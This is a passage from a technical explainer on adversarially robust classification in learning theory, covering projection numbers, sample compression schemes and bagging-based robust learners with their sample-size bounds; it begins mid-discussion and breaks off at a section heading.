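These bounds apply to the size of the prediction error. They do not carry over to classifiers made by rounding the functions in a convex class, because those classifiers form a binary class, which is not convex.

### Projecting a vote back into the class

For binary classes, a proper learner can still use a vote if some hypothesis in H agrees with the vote wherever the vote is decisive. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, measure how decisive it has to be. The *projection number* k_p of H is the smallest whole number k ≥ 2 with the following property:

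For every finite collection of hypotheses from H, with repeats allowed, some hypothesis in H agrees with the collection's majority vote at every input where fewer than 1/k of the collection's hypotheses vote against it.

Intervals on the line have projection number k_p = 3. The majority vote of (0, 6), (0, 2) and (4, 6) is not an interval, yet at most one voter in three disagrees with it at any point. Since 1/3 is less than 1/2, k_p = 2 would require an interval that matches this majority everywhere, so k_p cannot be 2. For k_p = 3, an interval only has to match the majority on inputs where fewer than a third of the voters disagree with the majority. At any three of these inputs, the fractions of voters who disagree add up to less than 1, so at least one voter agrees with the majority at all three. That voter is an interval, so the majority never has the pattern 1, 0, 1 on these inputs, and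 some interval matches it on all of them.

The same argument works whenever there is a number k such that every labelled set that no hypothesis fits has a subset of at most k points that no hypothesis fits. The projection number is then at most k, at least when the set of inputs is finite. Bousquet and colleagues call the smallest such k the dual Helly number, after Helly's theorem on intersections of convex sets. For halfspaces and finitely many inputs in n dimensions, Kirchberger's theorem gives k = n + 2.

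Hanneke and Shaeiri use this property to build a proper robust learner. Like their binomial bagging method, it runs RERM on every subset of the sample, but it then replaces the majority vote with a hypothesis in H that agrees with the vote wherever fewer than 1/k_p of the hypotheses RERM produced disagree with it.

The proof bounds the learner's error by removing one example (x_i, y_i) from the sample. If the learner's new output mislabels some z_i in U(x_i), then at least a fraction 1/k_p of the RERM outputs must be wrong at z_i. If fewer were wrong, the majority would be correct at z_i by a large enough margin that the projected hypothesis would agree with it. An ordinary majority vote fails only when at least half of the outputs are wrong, so the projected hypothesis tolerates fewer wrong outputs, and the bound on its error increases with k_p.

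In the realizable setting, RERM labels every perturbation of its training examples correctly, so a voter can be wrong at z_i only if its subset leaves out example i. Few subsets leave out all of any given large group of examples. Because H has VC dimension d, there are also few possible patterns of errors at the points z_i. Hanneke and Shaeiri combine these facts to show that when each example is left out in turn, the learner fails on at most order k_p d log k_p of them.

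This bounds the expected robust risk, but PAC learning needs a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ. Hanneke and Shaeiri's improper learner gets one by taking a vote over classifiers trained on different initial portions of the sample. A proper learner cannot do this, because the vote might leave H. Instead it trains the projected hypotheses on those portions and uses the fact that at least half of them have no more than twice the average robust risk. A random selection of order log(1/δ) of them very probably includes a good one, and the learner picks the one with the fewest robust errors on examples it has held back. In total it needs order

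(k_p d log k_p + log(1/δ))/ε

examples in the realizable setting, for every perturbation map. The proof does not cover the agnostic setting, where even the best hypothesis may make robust errors on examples that RERM has seen.

For learning without an adversary, Bousquet and colleagues' earlier bound was of order k_p²(d log k_p + log(1/δ))/ε. The new bound is smaller by a factor of k_p in the first term and k_p² in the second, and it holds with or without an adversary. The new bound is not always tight. For halfspaces, where d = n + 1 and k_p = n + 2, its first term is of order n² log n/ε. Bousquet and colleagues showed that without an adversary, the support vector machine, a proper learner that keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example, needs only order (n + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

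Because k_p depends only on H, the projected learner can succeed with perturbation maps for which RERM fails. For example, let H be the halfspaces in the plane, with 2^N points on a circle, one for each string of N bits, and N inputs near the centre, all with label +1. The adversary can leave the i-th input alone or replace it with any circle point whose string has a 1 in position i. A line can separate any one circle point from all the other points, so for every string some halfspace fails on exactly the examples where the string has a 1. The robust loss class therefore has dimension at least N, and RERM may return the halfspace that is correct on the examples in the sample and fails on all the others. But d is at most 3 and k_p is at most 4 for every N, so the number of examples the projected learner needs does not depend on N.

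The class in the impossibility theorem must have an infinite projection number, since otherwise this learner would succeed on it. To check this directly, let every hypothesis in H_m vote once, and let M be the number of voters. The majority outputs +1 throughout block m's perturbation sets, with at most one voter disagreeing at any point. All the voters agree everywhere else. If k is less than M, the fraction disagreeing is below 1/k everywhere, so a projected hypothesis would have to match the majority vote at every input. No hypothesis in the class does, because each member of H_m outputs −1 at its private points and hypotheses from other blocks output −1 at the centres of block m. The projection number is therefore at least M, which is 3 for m = 1 and 15 for m = 2 and grows without limit as m increases.

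### Whether any condition is also necessary

A proper learner can succeed even when the robust loss class has infinite VC dimension, the perturbation sets have no size limit and the projection number k_p is infinite. One example extends Cullina and colleagues' class, in which each hypothesis gives label 1 to a single grid point, by using a separate grid for every dimension n. In dimension n, the perturbation sets have 3^n points and the robust loss class shatters n examples, so neither the set size nor the VC dimension is bounded. Any number of different hypotheses produce a vote of 0 everywhere, since at most one of them outputs 1 at each point. No hypothesis in the class matches that vote, so k_p is infinite.

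Yet a proper learner needs no data for this class. Every hypothesis fails on every example with label 1, because each perturbation set has at least three points and the hypothesis labels at most one of them correctly. The learner therefore only has to avoid errors on examples with label 0. It can choose its point p at random from L points spaced so far apart that the adversary cannot move any input onto two of them. The expected extra risk is then at most 1/L. If L is at least 1/(εδ), the extra risk is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, in both the realizable and agnostic settings.

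Proper learning therefore does not require finite v. Montasser relates this to Vapnik's general theory of learning, in which uniform convergence is sufficient but not always necessary for learning.

No condition on H and U is known to be both necessary and sufficient for proper robust learning. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022) defines a dimension that is finite exactly when some learner, proper or improper, can robustly learn H under U. A finite dimension does not guarantee that a proper learner will succeed, because Montasser's 2026 results imply that the dimension is at most of order d, which makes it finite for the class in the impossibility theorem. No condition on H alone can be both necessary and sufficient, because a proper learner can learn that class when U(x) contains only x.

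## Building an improper learner from sample compression

Improper learners need no condition beyond finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation map. Montasser and colleagues proved this in 2019 using sample compression, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1986. They could not rely on uniform convergence of the robust risk because it may fail. If a few training examples are enough to rebuild a classifier that fits the whole sample, that classifier will probably do well on new data.

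### Why a few examples can be enough

*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates sample compression with axis-aligned rectangles in the plane, where points inside the true rectangle have label 1 and points outside it have label 0. A natural learner returns the smallest rectangle that contains every sampled point with label 1. At most four of those points determine it: the leftmost, the rightmost, the highest and the lowest. We can redraw the rectangle from these points alone and recover the label of every point in the sample, however large the sample is. We can discard the points with label 0 because they lie outside the true rectangle, which contains the learner's rectangle.

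A *sample compression scheme* for H consists of two fixed rules. The compression rule takes any sample that some hypothesis in H fits perfectly and keeps a few of its examples, sometimes with a short string of extra bits. The reconstruction rule takes only what the first rule kept and returns a classifier that is correct on the whole original sample. This classifier need not belong to H. The size of the scheme is the largest number of examples and bits it keeps.

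In a robust scheme, the rebuilt classifier must make no robust errors on the sample, provided some hypothesis in H makes none. Rectangles have a robust scheme that keeps four examples for any perturbation map. The learner now takes the smallest rectangle that contains every perturbation of the sampled points with label 1. In each of the four directions, one example's perturbations reach furthest, so four examples still determine the rectangle. Perturbations of the points with label 0 stay outside it for the same reason as before.

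Montasser and colleagues show that a robust scheme leads to a low robust risk. Suppose the reconstruction rule builds a classifier h from k of the m examples, and h makes no robust errors on the sample. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_U(h) ≤ (k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

To prove this, first fix k positions in the sample before drawing it, say the first k. The examples in those positions determine h, and the other m − k examples are independent of h. If the robust risk of h is above ε, h is robustly correct on all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−k), which is at most e^(−ε(m−k)). In reality the learner chooses the positions after seeing the data, so the proof has to cover every choice. There are m^k ordered choices, allowing repeats. The probability that any of them gives a classifier with risk above ε and no robust errors on the sample is therefore at most

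m^k · e^(−ε(m−k)),

and this equals δ when ε is the right-hand side of the bound.

For rectangles, with k = 4, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.032. With k = 50, m = 10,000 and the same δ, it is about 0.047. Nearly all of the second bound comes from the number of choices, since k ln m is 460.5 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6. Reducing δ to one in a million raises this bound only to 0.048. If the scheme also keeps b extra bits, there are 2^b times as many possible classifiers, which adds b ln 2 to the numerator.

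Littlestone and Warmuth used the same argument for ordinary error. It also works for robust loss because it depends only on whether h fails on each example, not on how many perturbations could cause the failure. The argument holds even if the robust loss class has infinite VC dimension, because it covers only the m^k classifiers that the reconstruction rule can build from the sample, rather than all of H.

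The bound also implies that the class in the impossibility theorem has no robust scheme of bounded size that always rebuilds a member of H, because such a scheme would give a proper learner. For ordinary loss, however, *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Chernikov, 2026) proves that every class of VC dimension d has a scheme that always rebuilds a member of the class, with a size at most exponential in d.

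### The 2019 algorithm

To use the bound in the realizable setting, a learner has to find a classifier that depends on few examples and makes no robust errors on the sample. RERM on the whole sample makes no robust errors, but its output may depend on all m examples. Montasser and colleagues instead run RERM on many small subsets and combine the resulting classifiers in a vote, because a classifier trained on only one small subset may make robust errors on the rest of the sample.

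The learner first fixes a number n of order d and runs RERM on every subset of n examples. This produces a finite pool of hypotheses, each describable by naming n examples. The pool is far too large to compute in practice, since 10,000 examples have more than 10^135 subsets of size 50. Ordinary learning theory gives an n large enough that, whenever some hypothesis in H perfectly fits a distribution on labelled points, n random points from that distribution have a positive chance of ruling out every hypothesis with ordinary error of 1/3 or more.

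Next, the learner inflates the sample by replacing each example (x, y) with the pairs (z, y) for all z in U(x). A classifier makes no robust errors on the original sample exactly when it makes no ordinary errors on the inflated one, so the learner can use methods designed for ordinary error. Two examples with different labels cannot share a perturbation, because then no hypothesis could be robustly correct on both.

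The inflated sample may be infinite, but the later boosting step requires a finite set. The learner therefore groups perturbations together when exactly the same hypotheses in the pool are wrong on them, and keeps one representative from each group. Any vote among pool hypotheses is then either correct on every perturbation in a group or wrong on all of them, so a vote that is correct on every representative is correct on the whole inflated sample.

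The dual VC dimension limits the number of groups. Each perturbation produces a pattern of right and wrong answers across the pool, and a pool of P hypotheses allows at most (eP/d*)^(d*) patterns. This is the usual bound on the number of ways a class can label a sample, with inputs and hypotheses swapped. Data from a single block of the impossibility construction produce far fewer patterns, because each perturbation there causes an error in at most one hypothesis from the block. At most P + 1 representatives therefore remain, even if the perturbation sets are infinite.

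The learner needs the pool to contain a hypothesis with weighted error below 1/3, whatever the weights on the representatives. By the choice of n, there are n representatives such that every hypothesis in H that is correct on all of them has weighted error below 1/3. Each of these is a perturbation of some training example, so some subset of n training examples includes all the examples they came from. The pool contains the hypothesis that RERM returned for this subset. That hypothesis is correct on every perturbation of every example in the subset, including the n representatives, so its weighted error is below 1/3. Ordinary ERM would not be enough, because its hypothesis might be correct on the training examples and wrong on their perturbations.

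Boosting combines these moderately accurate hypotheses into a vote that is correct everywhere. Montasser and colleagues use a standard version called α-Boost. Suppose there are N representatives, each with starting weight 1. In each round the learner picks a pool hypothesis that is right on at least two thirds of the total weight, adds it to the vote, and multiplies the weight of each representative it got right by e^(−1/6), or about 0.85. The total weight falls by at least 10.23% per round, so after T rounds it is at most N · e^(−0.1023T). A representative with C correct votes has weight e^(−C/6). This cannot exceed the total, and therefore

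C ≥ 0.613T − 6 ln N.

After 108 ln N rounds, at least 5/9 of the votes are correct on each representative. The majority vote therefore makes no robust errors on the sample. Taking this vote makes the learner improper, since the vote may lie outside H.

The vote is already good enough for learning. It has order log N voters, and log N is at most of order d·d*·log(m/d). Each voter requires n examples, so the classifier depends on order d²·d*·log(m/d) examples. This number grows slowly enough with m that the compression bound still tends to zero. If each perturbation set has at most M points, N is at most mM and the classifier depends on only order d log(mM) examples, which is how the 2019 paper obtained a sample bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of perturbations.

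A final step, which Montasser and colleagues take from work on ordinary compression, removes the dependence on m by replacing the full vote with a random selection of its voters. The dual VC dimension governs how many random voters are needed to approximate a large vote at every input, so order d* voters are enough to keep the share of correct votes at every perturbation within 1/18 of its original value. The 5/9 margin was chosen to allow for this loss. Since 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, more than half the selected voters are still correct on every perturbation of every training example.

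The final classifier is a majority vote of order d* hypotheses, each built from n examples, where n is of order d. The compression rule stores those examples in order, and the reconstruction rule splits them into groups of n, runs RERM on each group and takes the majority vote. The scheme's size is of order d·d*, regardless of the sample size.

For the class that no proper learner can robustly learn, this is a small constant. Its VC dimension is 1. Its dual VC dimension is 3 because three hypotheses from different blocks produce all eight label patterns across the inputs.

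### The exponential worst case

Using the scheme's size in the compression bound and solving for m, Montasser and colleagues find that

order (d·d*·log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε

examples are enough in the realizable setting. They also reduce the agnostic setting to the realizable one, at the cost of a factor of about 1/ε and some logarithms.

How useful this bound is depends on d*. For halfspaces in n dimensions, d* is of order n, so the bound is of order n² up to logarithms, while RERM needs only order n examples against norm balls. In the worst case, a class with d = 10 can have d* = 2,047, so d·d* = 20,470. Ignoring constant factors, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the first term of the bound is about 5.3 million examples, while the newer bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε is about 290.

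The 2019 bound was the best general one for seven years. Montasser and colleagues asked at the time whether the dependence on d could be linear, perhaps through a better analysis of the same learner or through a different improper learner. They also suggested that progress on sample compression could help. In August 2026, Montasser used bagging to prove a bound linear in d.

### The sample compression conjecture

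The 2019 algorithm adapts a scheme for ordinary loss that Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff published in 2016. Their scheme answered a question from 1986, when Littlestone and Warmuth showed that a class with a compression scheme of bounded size is learnable and asked whether the converse holds. Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that every class of VC dimension d has a scheme of size proportional to d. Early schemes based on boosting kept on the order of d log m of a sample's m examples, so their size grew with the sample.

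Moran and Yehudayoff were the first to show that every class of finite VC dimension has a compression scheme whose size does not depend on m. According to *Sample compression schemes for balls in structurally sparse graphs* (2026), their scheme has size of order K log K, where K = d·d*, so its size can be exponential in d. The same paper gives a counting argument by Floyd and Warmuth that some classes of VC dimension d need a scheme of size at least d, so a linear bound would be the best possible in general. In April 2026, the paper still described the conjecture as "wide open".

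Floyd and Warmuth suggested compressing a general class by placing it inside a larger extremal class. Extremal classes are highly structured and have compression schemes no larger than their VC dimension. Cai and colleagues recount that the dual dimension also rules out this approach, because an extremal class of VC dimension k has dual dimension at most 2k + 1, and enlarging a class never lowers its dual dimension. A class with d = 10 and d* = 2,047 therefore fits only inside extremal classes of VC dimension 1,023 or more.

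In November 2026, Cai and colleagues at Google proved that every class of VC dimension d has a compression scheme that keeps order d² log² d examples and order d log² d extra bits. Cogentic, a system of several AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model, found the proof without hints for about $344. It began with a scheme of size about d^16 and, ignoring logarithmic factors, lowered the exponent to 6, then 3, then 2. The human authors then simplified the proof. Chernikov confirms that the linear conjecture is still open.

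### How the new scheme avoids the dual dimension

Moran and Yehudayoff's scheme specifies its voters one at a time and may need order d* of them, whereas Cai and colleagues specify all the voters together. Suppose H is finite (a separate argument extends the result to infinite classes), with its hypotheses in an order fixed before any data is seen. The compression rule keeps a set W of sampled points without their labels. Hypotheses that agree on all of W form a cell, and the first hypothesis in each cell is its representative. Since H and the order are fixed in advance, W alone is enough to reconstruct the full list of representatives.

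For thresholds on a line, W = {3, 7} creates three cells: the thresholds that label both points 1, those that label only 3 as 1, and those that label neither point 1. In general, w points create at most (w + 1)^d cells. A few hundred points can therefore specify a very large number of voters.

The scheme also weights the voters, using the multiplicative weights algorithm, a close relative of boosting. In each round, the compression rule finds the sampled point where the current weighted vote is most wrong, keeps that point with its label, and lowers the weight of the representatives that mislabel it. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of representatives. That logarithm is at most d·log(w + 1), so order d log d labelled examples are enough. The reconstruction rule repeats the calculation from those examples. The final vote may have exponentially many voters, but the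 scheme never has to reduce them to a short list, which is the step that introduced d*.

This works only if the representatives can be weighted so that, at every sampled point, the wrong ones have at most a quarter of the weight. Most of the proof goes into finding a small W for which this is possible. The construction starts with one cell, containing all of H, and puts all the weight on a hypothesis that fits the sample. Each round moves weight towards hypotheses that come earlier in their cells, allowing slightly more error at each point, and then adds points to W that split the cells. If the representatives then have at least a quarter of the total weight, the construction stops. Otherwise, the entropy of the cell weights, which measures how evenly the weight is spread over the cells, has risen by more than 1/128 of a bit.

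The entropy is at most d·log₂(w + 1). This bound grows only logarithmically in the size of W, while the entropy grows by a fixed amount each round, so the construction stops within order d log d rounds. When it stops, the hypotheses that are wrong at any given sampled point have at most 1/16 of the total weight. The representatives have at least 1/4 of the total weight, so at most a quarter of their weight is on hypotheses that are wrong at that point. Each round adds order d log d points to W, and a last batch of order d² log² d points may follow, so the final size is at most order d² log² d.

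### Whether it works for robust loss

Cai and colleagues apply their result to classes with more than two labels and to real-valued functions, but not to robust loss. As of early December 2026, no robust version for arbitrary perturbation maps seems to have appeared.

For finite perturbation sets, *Sample Compression Scheme Reductions* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2024) already gives a general method, which applies an ordinary compression scheme to the inflated sample. The ordinary scheme keeps perturbed points, so the robust scheme stores the original example for each one and a number identifying the perturbation. If each set has at most M points, this number takes about log₂ M bits. An ordinary scheme of size f(d) therefore gives a robust scheme of order f(d)·log M, and the new scheme gives order d² log² d · log M. This does not reduce the number of examples needed for learning, because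 RERM already succeeds with a sample size that depends on d and M only through d log M.

The log M factor disappears for *stable* schemes, which keep the same examples even if some of the others are deleted from the sample. The support vector machine for halfspaces is stable, and in n dimensions at most n + 1 training points determine its boundary. To make it robust, Attias and colleagues run it on all perturbations of the sample and keep the original examples that the boundary-determining points came from. Running it again on all perturbations of these examples gives the same boundary.

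The result is a proper learner, and the compression bound applies with k = n + 1 for any finite perturbation sets. In the plane, k = 3, even for perturbation maps on which RERM can fail, like the earlier one with points on a circle.

The new scheme is not obviously stable, because the choice of W depends on an optimisation over the whole sample. Infinite perturbation sets are a bigger difficulty, since no fixed number of bits can identify one perturbation among infinitely many. The 2019 algorithm doesn't need to identify one, because it builds each voter by running RERM on original examples, which accounts for all their perturbations. In the new scheme, however, the cells depend on how hypotheses label the exact points in W.

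Defining the cells by robust errors on the original examples instead may produce too many cells. The proof needs at most (w + 1)^d cells, but in block m of the impossibility construction, w centres split the hypotheses into 2^w cells whenever w is at most m. This rules out only the most direct adaptation. Attias and colleagues list the general question as an open problem: if a class has an ordinary scheme of size f(d), does it also have a robust scheme of order f(d) for every perturbation map?

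They also give an example of a robustly learnable class that has no robust scheme of bounded size, even though the adversary has only two options for each input. This example does not settle their question. The 2019 algorithm gives a bounded scheme for every class of finite VC dimension, so their example must have infinite VC dimension.

Even if the new scheme extends to robust loss, the compression bound would give a sample size that grows roughly as d², which is worse than the linear bound from bagging.

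## Majority votes over resampled data

Bagging, a method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, is much simpler than the compression scheme: train the same procedure on many random resamples of the data, then let the results vote. In August 2026, Montasser proved that bagging RERM robustly learns every class of finite VC dimension, under every perturbation map, from order

(d + log(1/δ))/ε

examples in the realizable setting. Hanneke and Shaeiri published the same bound in September, with a different way of resampling and a different proof. They worked independently and had their results before Montasser's preprint appeared, though they credit Montasser with getting there slightly earlier. All three researchers developed some of their ideas with AI models, among them ChatGPT 5.6.

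### The two algorithms

To build each voter, Montasser's learner picks a number t at random between m/4 and m − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t examples of the sample, and runs RERM on this draw, called a bootstrap sample. Some examples appear in it several times, and it misses any given one of the t examples with probability (1 − 1/t)^t, or about 37%. After on the order of d* + log(1/δ) repetitions, the learner outputs the majority vote of the hypotheses.

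Hanneke and Shaeiri's *binomial bagging* keeps each example independently with probability 1/2. The exact version runs RERM on each of the 2^m subsets A of the sample, including the empty one, to get a hypothesis h_A, and gives an input z the label that at least half of the h_A give it. To get a guarantee with probability 1 − δ, the learner does this on the first t examples for every t from m/4 to m − 1, then takes a majority vote of the resulting votes.

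Running the exact version is infeasible because even 100 examples have more than 10^30 subsets, but a random selection of subsets approximates it well. Both learners use RERM as a black box with a fixed rule for breaking ties. Unlike the 2019 algorithm, they don't need to list or group perturbations.

### Errors that rarely coincide

A single RERM output may have a bad perturbation near most test examples. The vote fails at a perturbation only if about half of its members are wrong at that same point. To see how much this helps, write h_S for the hypothesis that RERM returns on a random sample S of size m, and compare two quantities:

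average over (x, y) of the share of samples S for which h_S is wrong somewhere in U(x);

average over (x, y) of the largest share of samples S for which h_S is wrong at one fixed z in U(x).

The first quantity is the expected robust risk of RERM, where the adversary sees h_S before picking z. For the class in the impossibility theorem, this risk can stay above 1/4 at every sample size. In the second quantity, the adversary must pick a single z to use against the hypotheses from all samples, just as it would when facing a vote. This quantity is at most of order (d/m)·log(m/d) for every class and perturbation map.

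We can expect the second quantity to be small. If RERM returns very different hypotheses on different samples, their errors tend to fall at different points. If it keeps returning the same hypothesis, that hypothesis has been robustly correct on many samples, so it probably has low robust risk. The proofs have to cover the cases between these extremes.

### At most 60d leave-one-out errors

Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof uses only a counting argument. Fix any sample of m examples on which some hypothesis in H makes no robust errors. For each i, remove example i, run binomial bagging on the other m − 1 examples, and check the vote on the perturbations of x_i. Call example i *hard* if the vote is wrong on at least one of them, and choose one such perturbation, z_i, as its witness. The claim is that the number of hard examples, q, is at most 60d.

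For each of the q hard examples i, the leave-one-out vote uses the 2^(m−1) subsets of the full sample that omit i. The vote is wrong at the witness z_i, so at least half of these subsets, and therefore at least a quarter of all 2^m subsets, give a hypothesis that is wrong there. On average over all subsets A, the hypothesis h_A is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the witnesses.

The average could come from a few very bad hypotheses, so the next step is to show that many subsets give a fairly bad one. Let g be the share of subsets for which h_A is wrong at q/5 or more witnesses. No hypothesis is wrong at more than q witnesses, and therefore

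q/4 ≤ g·q + (1 − g)·q/5,

which gives g ≥ 1/16. At least 2^m/16 subsets give a hypothesis with q/5 or more errors.

Now consider which witnesses each of these hypotheses gets wrong. The witnesses are q fixed points, and a hypothesis in H can label them in at most (eq/d)^d ways once q is at least d. This is Sauer's lemma, the same bound on labellings that gives uniform convergence in ordinary learning. The correct labels are fixed too, so there are at most (eq/d)^d patterns of errors. With 2^m/16 subsets and so few patterns, at least one pattern must come from

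2^m / (16·(eq/d)^d)

or more different subsets.

But a pattern with many errors can come from only a few subsets. If h_A is wrong at z_i, then A cannot contain example i, because RERM makes no robust errors on the examples it trains on, and z_i is a perturbation of x_i. Every subset that produces the pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples. At most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do so. Comparing the two counts gives

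2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows much faster with q. At q = 60d, it is 4,096^d, while the right side is 16 times about 163^d. Since 4,096 is about 25 times 163, the left side is already larger for every d ≥ 1, and it stays larger for greater q. So q must be below 60d. (If d = 0, the class has a single hypothesis, which makes no errors.)

The argument does not depend on the size of the perturbation sets or on the robust loss class, whose infinite dimension makes the usual proof for RERM fail. The adversary chooses each witness against a whole majority vote, so the same q points can be used for all 2^m hypotheses, and the VC dimension of H is enough to bound the number of ways those hypotheses can label the points.

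The constant 60 can be improved. Hanneke and Shaeiri mention another way to finish the proof, which uses information theory. At the witness of a hard example, a hypothesis can be wrong only if the coin toss omitted that example, and then it is wrong with probability at least 1/2. Learning whether it is wrong therefore gives at least 0.31 bits of information about the toss. The tosses are independent, so the whole pattern of errors carries at least 0.31q bits about them. But the pattern has at most (eq/d)^d possible values, so it carries at most d·log₂(eq/d) bits. The inequality 0.31q ≤ d·log₂(eq/d) fails when q ≥ 19d, so there are fewer than 19d hard examples.

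Suppose we draw m + 1 examples at random, train on m of them and test on the last. Each example is equally likely to be the last, and at most 60d of them are hard, so the vote has expected robust risk at most 60d/(m + 1).

### The class that defeats proper learners

The count is simpler and the bound smaller for the class in the impossibility theorem. In the block with 3s centres, each hypothesis fails on exactly s of them. Suppose the data are uniform over 2s of these centres.

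Only one hypothesis, the owner, is wrong at a private point, so the vote can fail there only if the owner gets at least half of the votes. If a hypothesis has private points near j different centres in the sample, RERM can return it only for subsets that omit all j centres, which make up at most a 2^(−j) share of the subsets. The hypothesis can therefore get at least half of the votes only if j is 0 or 1. If j is 10, it gets less than a thousandth of them.

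A hypothesis that fails mostly on centres missing from the sample could still win the vote, but a leave-one-out count shows that this rarely matters. Given m + 1 examples, example i is hard if the vote trained on the other m fails on it. Some hypothesis that fails on x_i then gets at least half of the votes from subsets without example i, so RERM returns it for at least a quarter of all the subsets. At most four hypotheses can be returned that often, and each fails on at most two of the sampled examples, because a hypothesis that fails on three or more is returned for at most 1/8 of the subsets. There are therefore at most eight hard examples, and the vote trained on m examples has expected robust risk at most 8/(m + 1).

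With s = 1,000 and 1,000 examples, this is below 1%. Every proper learner has expected robust risk of at least 25% on one of the same distributions. The argument holds however RERM breaks ties, even if it always picks the worst hypothesis that fits.

### Montasser's second-moment argument

Montasser begins with the distribution D rather than a fixed sample. For an example (x, y), let a(x, y) be the largest probability, over all z in U(x), that RERM trained on m random examples is wrong at z. The main lemma shows that the average of a² over D is at most of order d/m.

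If the adversary must fix a single perturbation φ(x) for every x before the learner sees any data, robust learning reduces to ordinary learning. A hypothesis h errs on (x, y) when h(φ(x)) ≠ y, the sets of examples on which the hypotheses err have VC dimension at most d, and RERM never errs on its own training examples. Results about ordinary learning therefore apply for any choice of φ. Montasser then chooses φ(x) to be the perturbation at which RERM is most often wrong across samples, or one with an error rate arbitrarily close to the highest. This φ can be fixed in advance because it depends on how RERM behaves across all samples. The worst perturbation for a single RERM output changes with the sample, so no φ fixed in advance can always match it.

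In ordinary learning, if two classifiers are trained on independent samples and each is correct on its own sample, the probability that both are wrong on a fresh example is at most of order d/m. With φ chosen as above, this probability is the average of a², since each classifier is wrong at φ(x) with probability a(x, y). Such a bound appeared in 2024, and Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) gave a short proof in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*.

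The proof uses the set G of examples on which a classifier trained in this way is wrong with probability above some level u. If G has probability β, about βm of the training examples fall in G, and the classifier is correct on all of them. Ordinary learning theory then limits how often it can be wrong within G, but by definition it is wrong on more than a fraction u of G on average. Both can be true only if β is at most of order d·log(e/u)/(um). Multiplying this bound by 2u and integrating over u from 0 to 1 bounds the average of the squared error probabilities. The factor u cancels the u in the denominator, so the integral is finite and the result is of order d/m. Without the square, the u in the denominator would remain and add a factor that grows with log(m/d). For some classes and some ways of breaking ties, the error of a single ERM does include a logarithmic factor.

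Rawal and Zhivotovskiy use this overlap bound to show that three voters are enough in ordinary learning. If each voter is an ERM output trained on a third of the data, the majority vote is wrong only where at least two voters are wrong, so it needs the fewest possible examples, up to a constant factor. Three voters are not enough against an adversary, who can search U(x) for a point where two voters are both wrong. Montasser proves that some classes require d* calls to RERM.

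To get a leave-one-out bound, Montasser applies the lemma to the uniform distribution over a fixed sample of m examples. Drawing m − 1 random examples from this distribution gives a bootstrap sample, which leaves out example i with probability (1 − 1/m)^(m−1), or at least 1/e. When the bootstrap sample includes example i, RERM is correct at every perturbation of x_i. Now suppose example i is hard, meaning that the vote trained without it is wrong at some perturbation z_i of x_i. Then at least half of the bootstrap samples that leave out example i give a wrong answer at z_i. These make up at least 1/(2e), or about 18%, of all bootstrap samples, so a² is at least 1/(4e²) for every hard example. Since the average of a² is at most of order d/m, the number of hard examples is at most of order d.

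Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's constants bound the average of a² by 960d/m, which leads to about 28,000d hard examples, compared with 60d from the counting proof. This gap comes from the proof methods and is no reason to prefer either form of resampling. Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof is also self-contained, whereas Montasser's depends on the overlap bound. But Montasser's lemma applies to RERM outputs on fresh samples from D, before any bagging, so it explains why bagging should work.

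### From an expected risk to a guarantee with high probability

A low expected risk does not guarantee a low risk with probability at least 1 − δ. Markov's inequality can convert a bound on expected risk into a high-probability bound, but it multiplies the number of examples by 1/δ. A better proof cannot always avoid this increase. In ordinary learning, the one-inclusion graph algorithm has the best possible expected error, yet some versions of it have a large error too often to meet the PAC requirement. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, found a general way to fix this problem, and both 2026 papers use it.

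The repair is to train on several initial portions, or prefixes, of the sample. Let f_t be the classifier trained on the first t examples, and suppose that the learner never makes more than M leave-one-out errors. Aden-Ali and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average risk of f_t over all t from m/4 to m − 1 is at most

4.82·(M + ln(2/δ))/m.

The proof tests each f_t on example t + 1, the first one not used to train it, and analyses the resulting sequence of errors both forwards and backwards. In the forward direction, example t + 1 is independent of f_t's training data, so the probability of an error equals the risk of f_t. The number of errors is therefore close to the sum of the risks, with high probability.

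For the backward direction, suppose we know which examples make up the first t + 1 but not their order. Each is equally likely to be in position t + 1. Since f_t depends only on which examples it trains on, this is a leave-one-out test with a random example left out, and the probability of an error is at most M/(t + 1). This bound holds regardless of the results of the tests on later examples. Concentration bounds for such sequences show that the total number of errors is close to the sum of these probabilities, with an extra term of order log(1/δ).

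Leaving out the shortest quarter of the prefixes removes a logarithmic factor from the bound. The terms M/(t + 1) sum to about M ln m over all t from 0 to m − 1, but to only about M ln 4, or 1.4M, over t from m/4 to m − 1.

For binomial bagging, M is 60d. The average risk of the prefix classifiers is then low, and the learner still has to turn them into one classifier. If their majority vote makes a robust error on an example, at least half of them are wrong at the same perturbation, so at least half make a robust error on that example. The vote's robust risk is therefore at most twice the average, or

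9.64·(60d + ln(2/δ))/m.

With d = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 117,000 examples are enough. Nearly all of that number comes from constants that the earlier figure of 290 left out. Using Markov's inequality would require 1.2 million examples for the same guarantee.

Montasser's random choice of t puts bootstrap samples from all the prefixes into a single vote, rather than a vote of votes. The proof keeps a safety margin at each stage. Call a prefix bad for an example if, at some perturbation, at least 1/8 of the hypotheses from its bootstrap samples are wrong. Montasser's leave-one-out bound also covers this stricter failure, with a larger constant. If at least 1/4 of the hypotheses from all prefixes together are wrong at one perturbation, then at least 1/7 of the prefixes are bad, so this is also rare. The learner uses only a random selection of voters, which changes the share of wrong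 votes by at most 1/8 at any point. That share is therefore below 3/8 at every perturbation of a typical example, and the majority is correct.

### Why the bound is optimal

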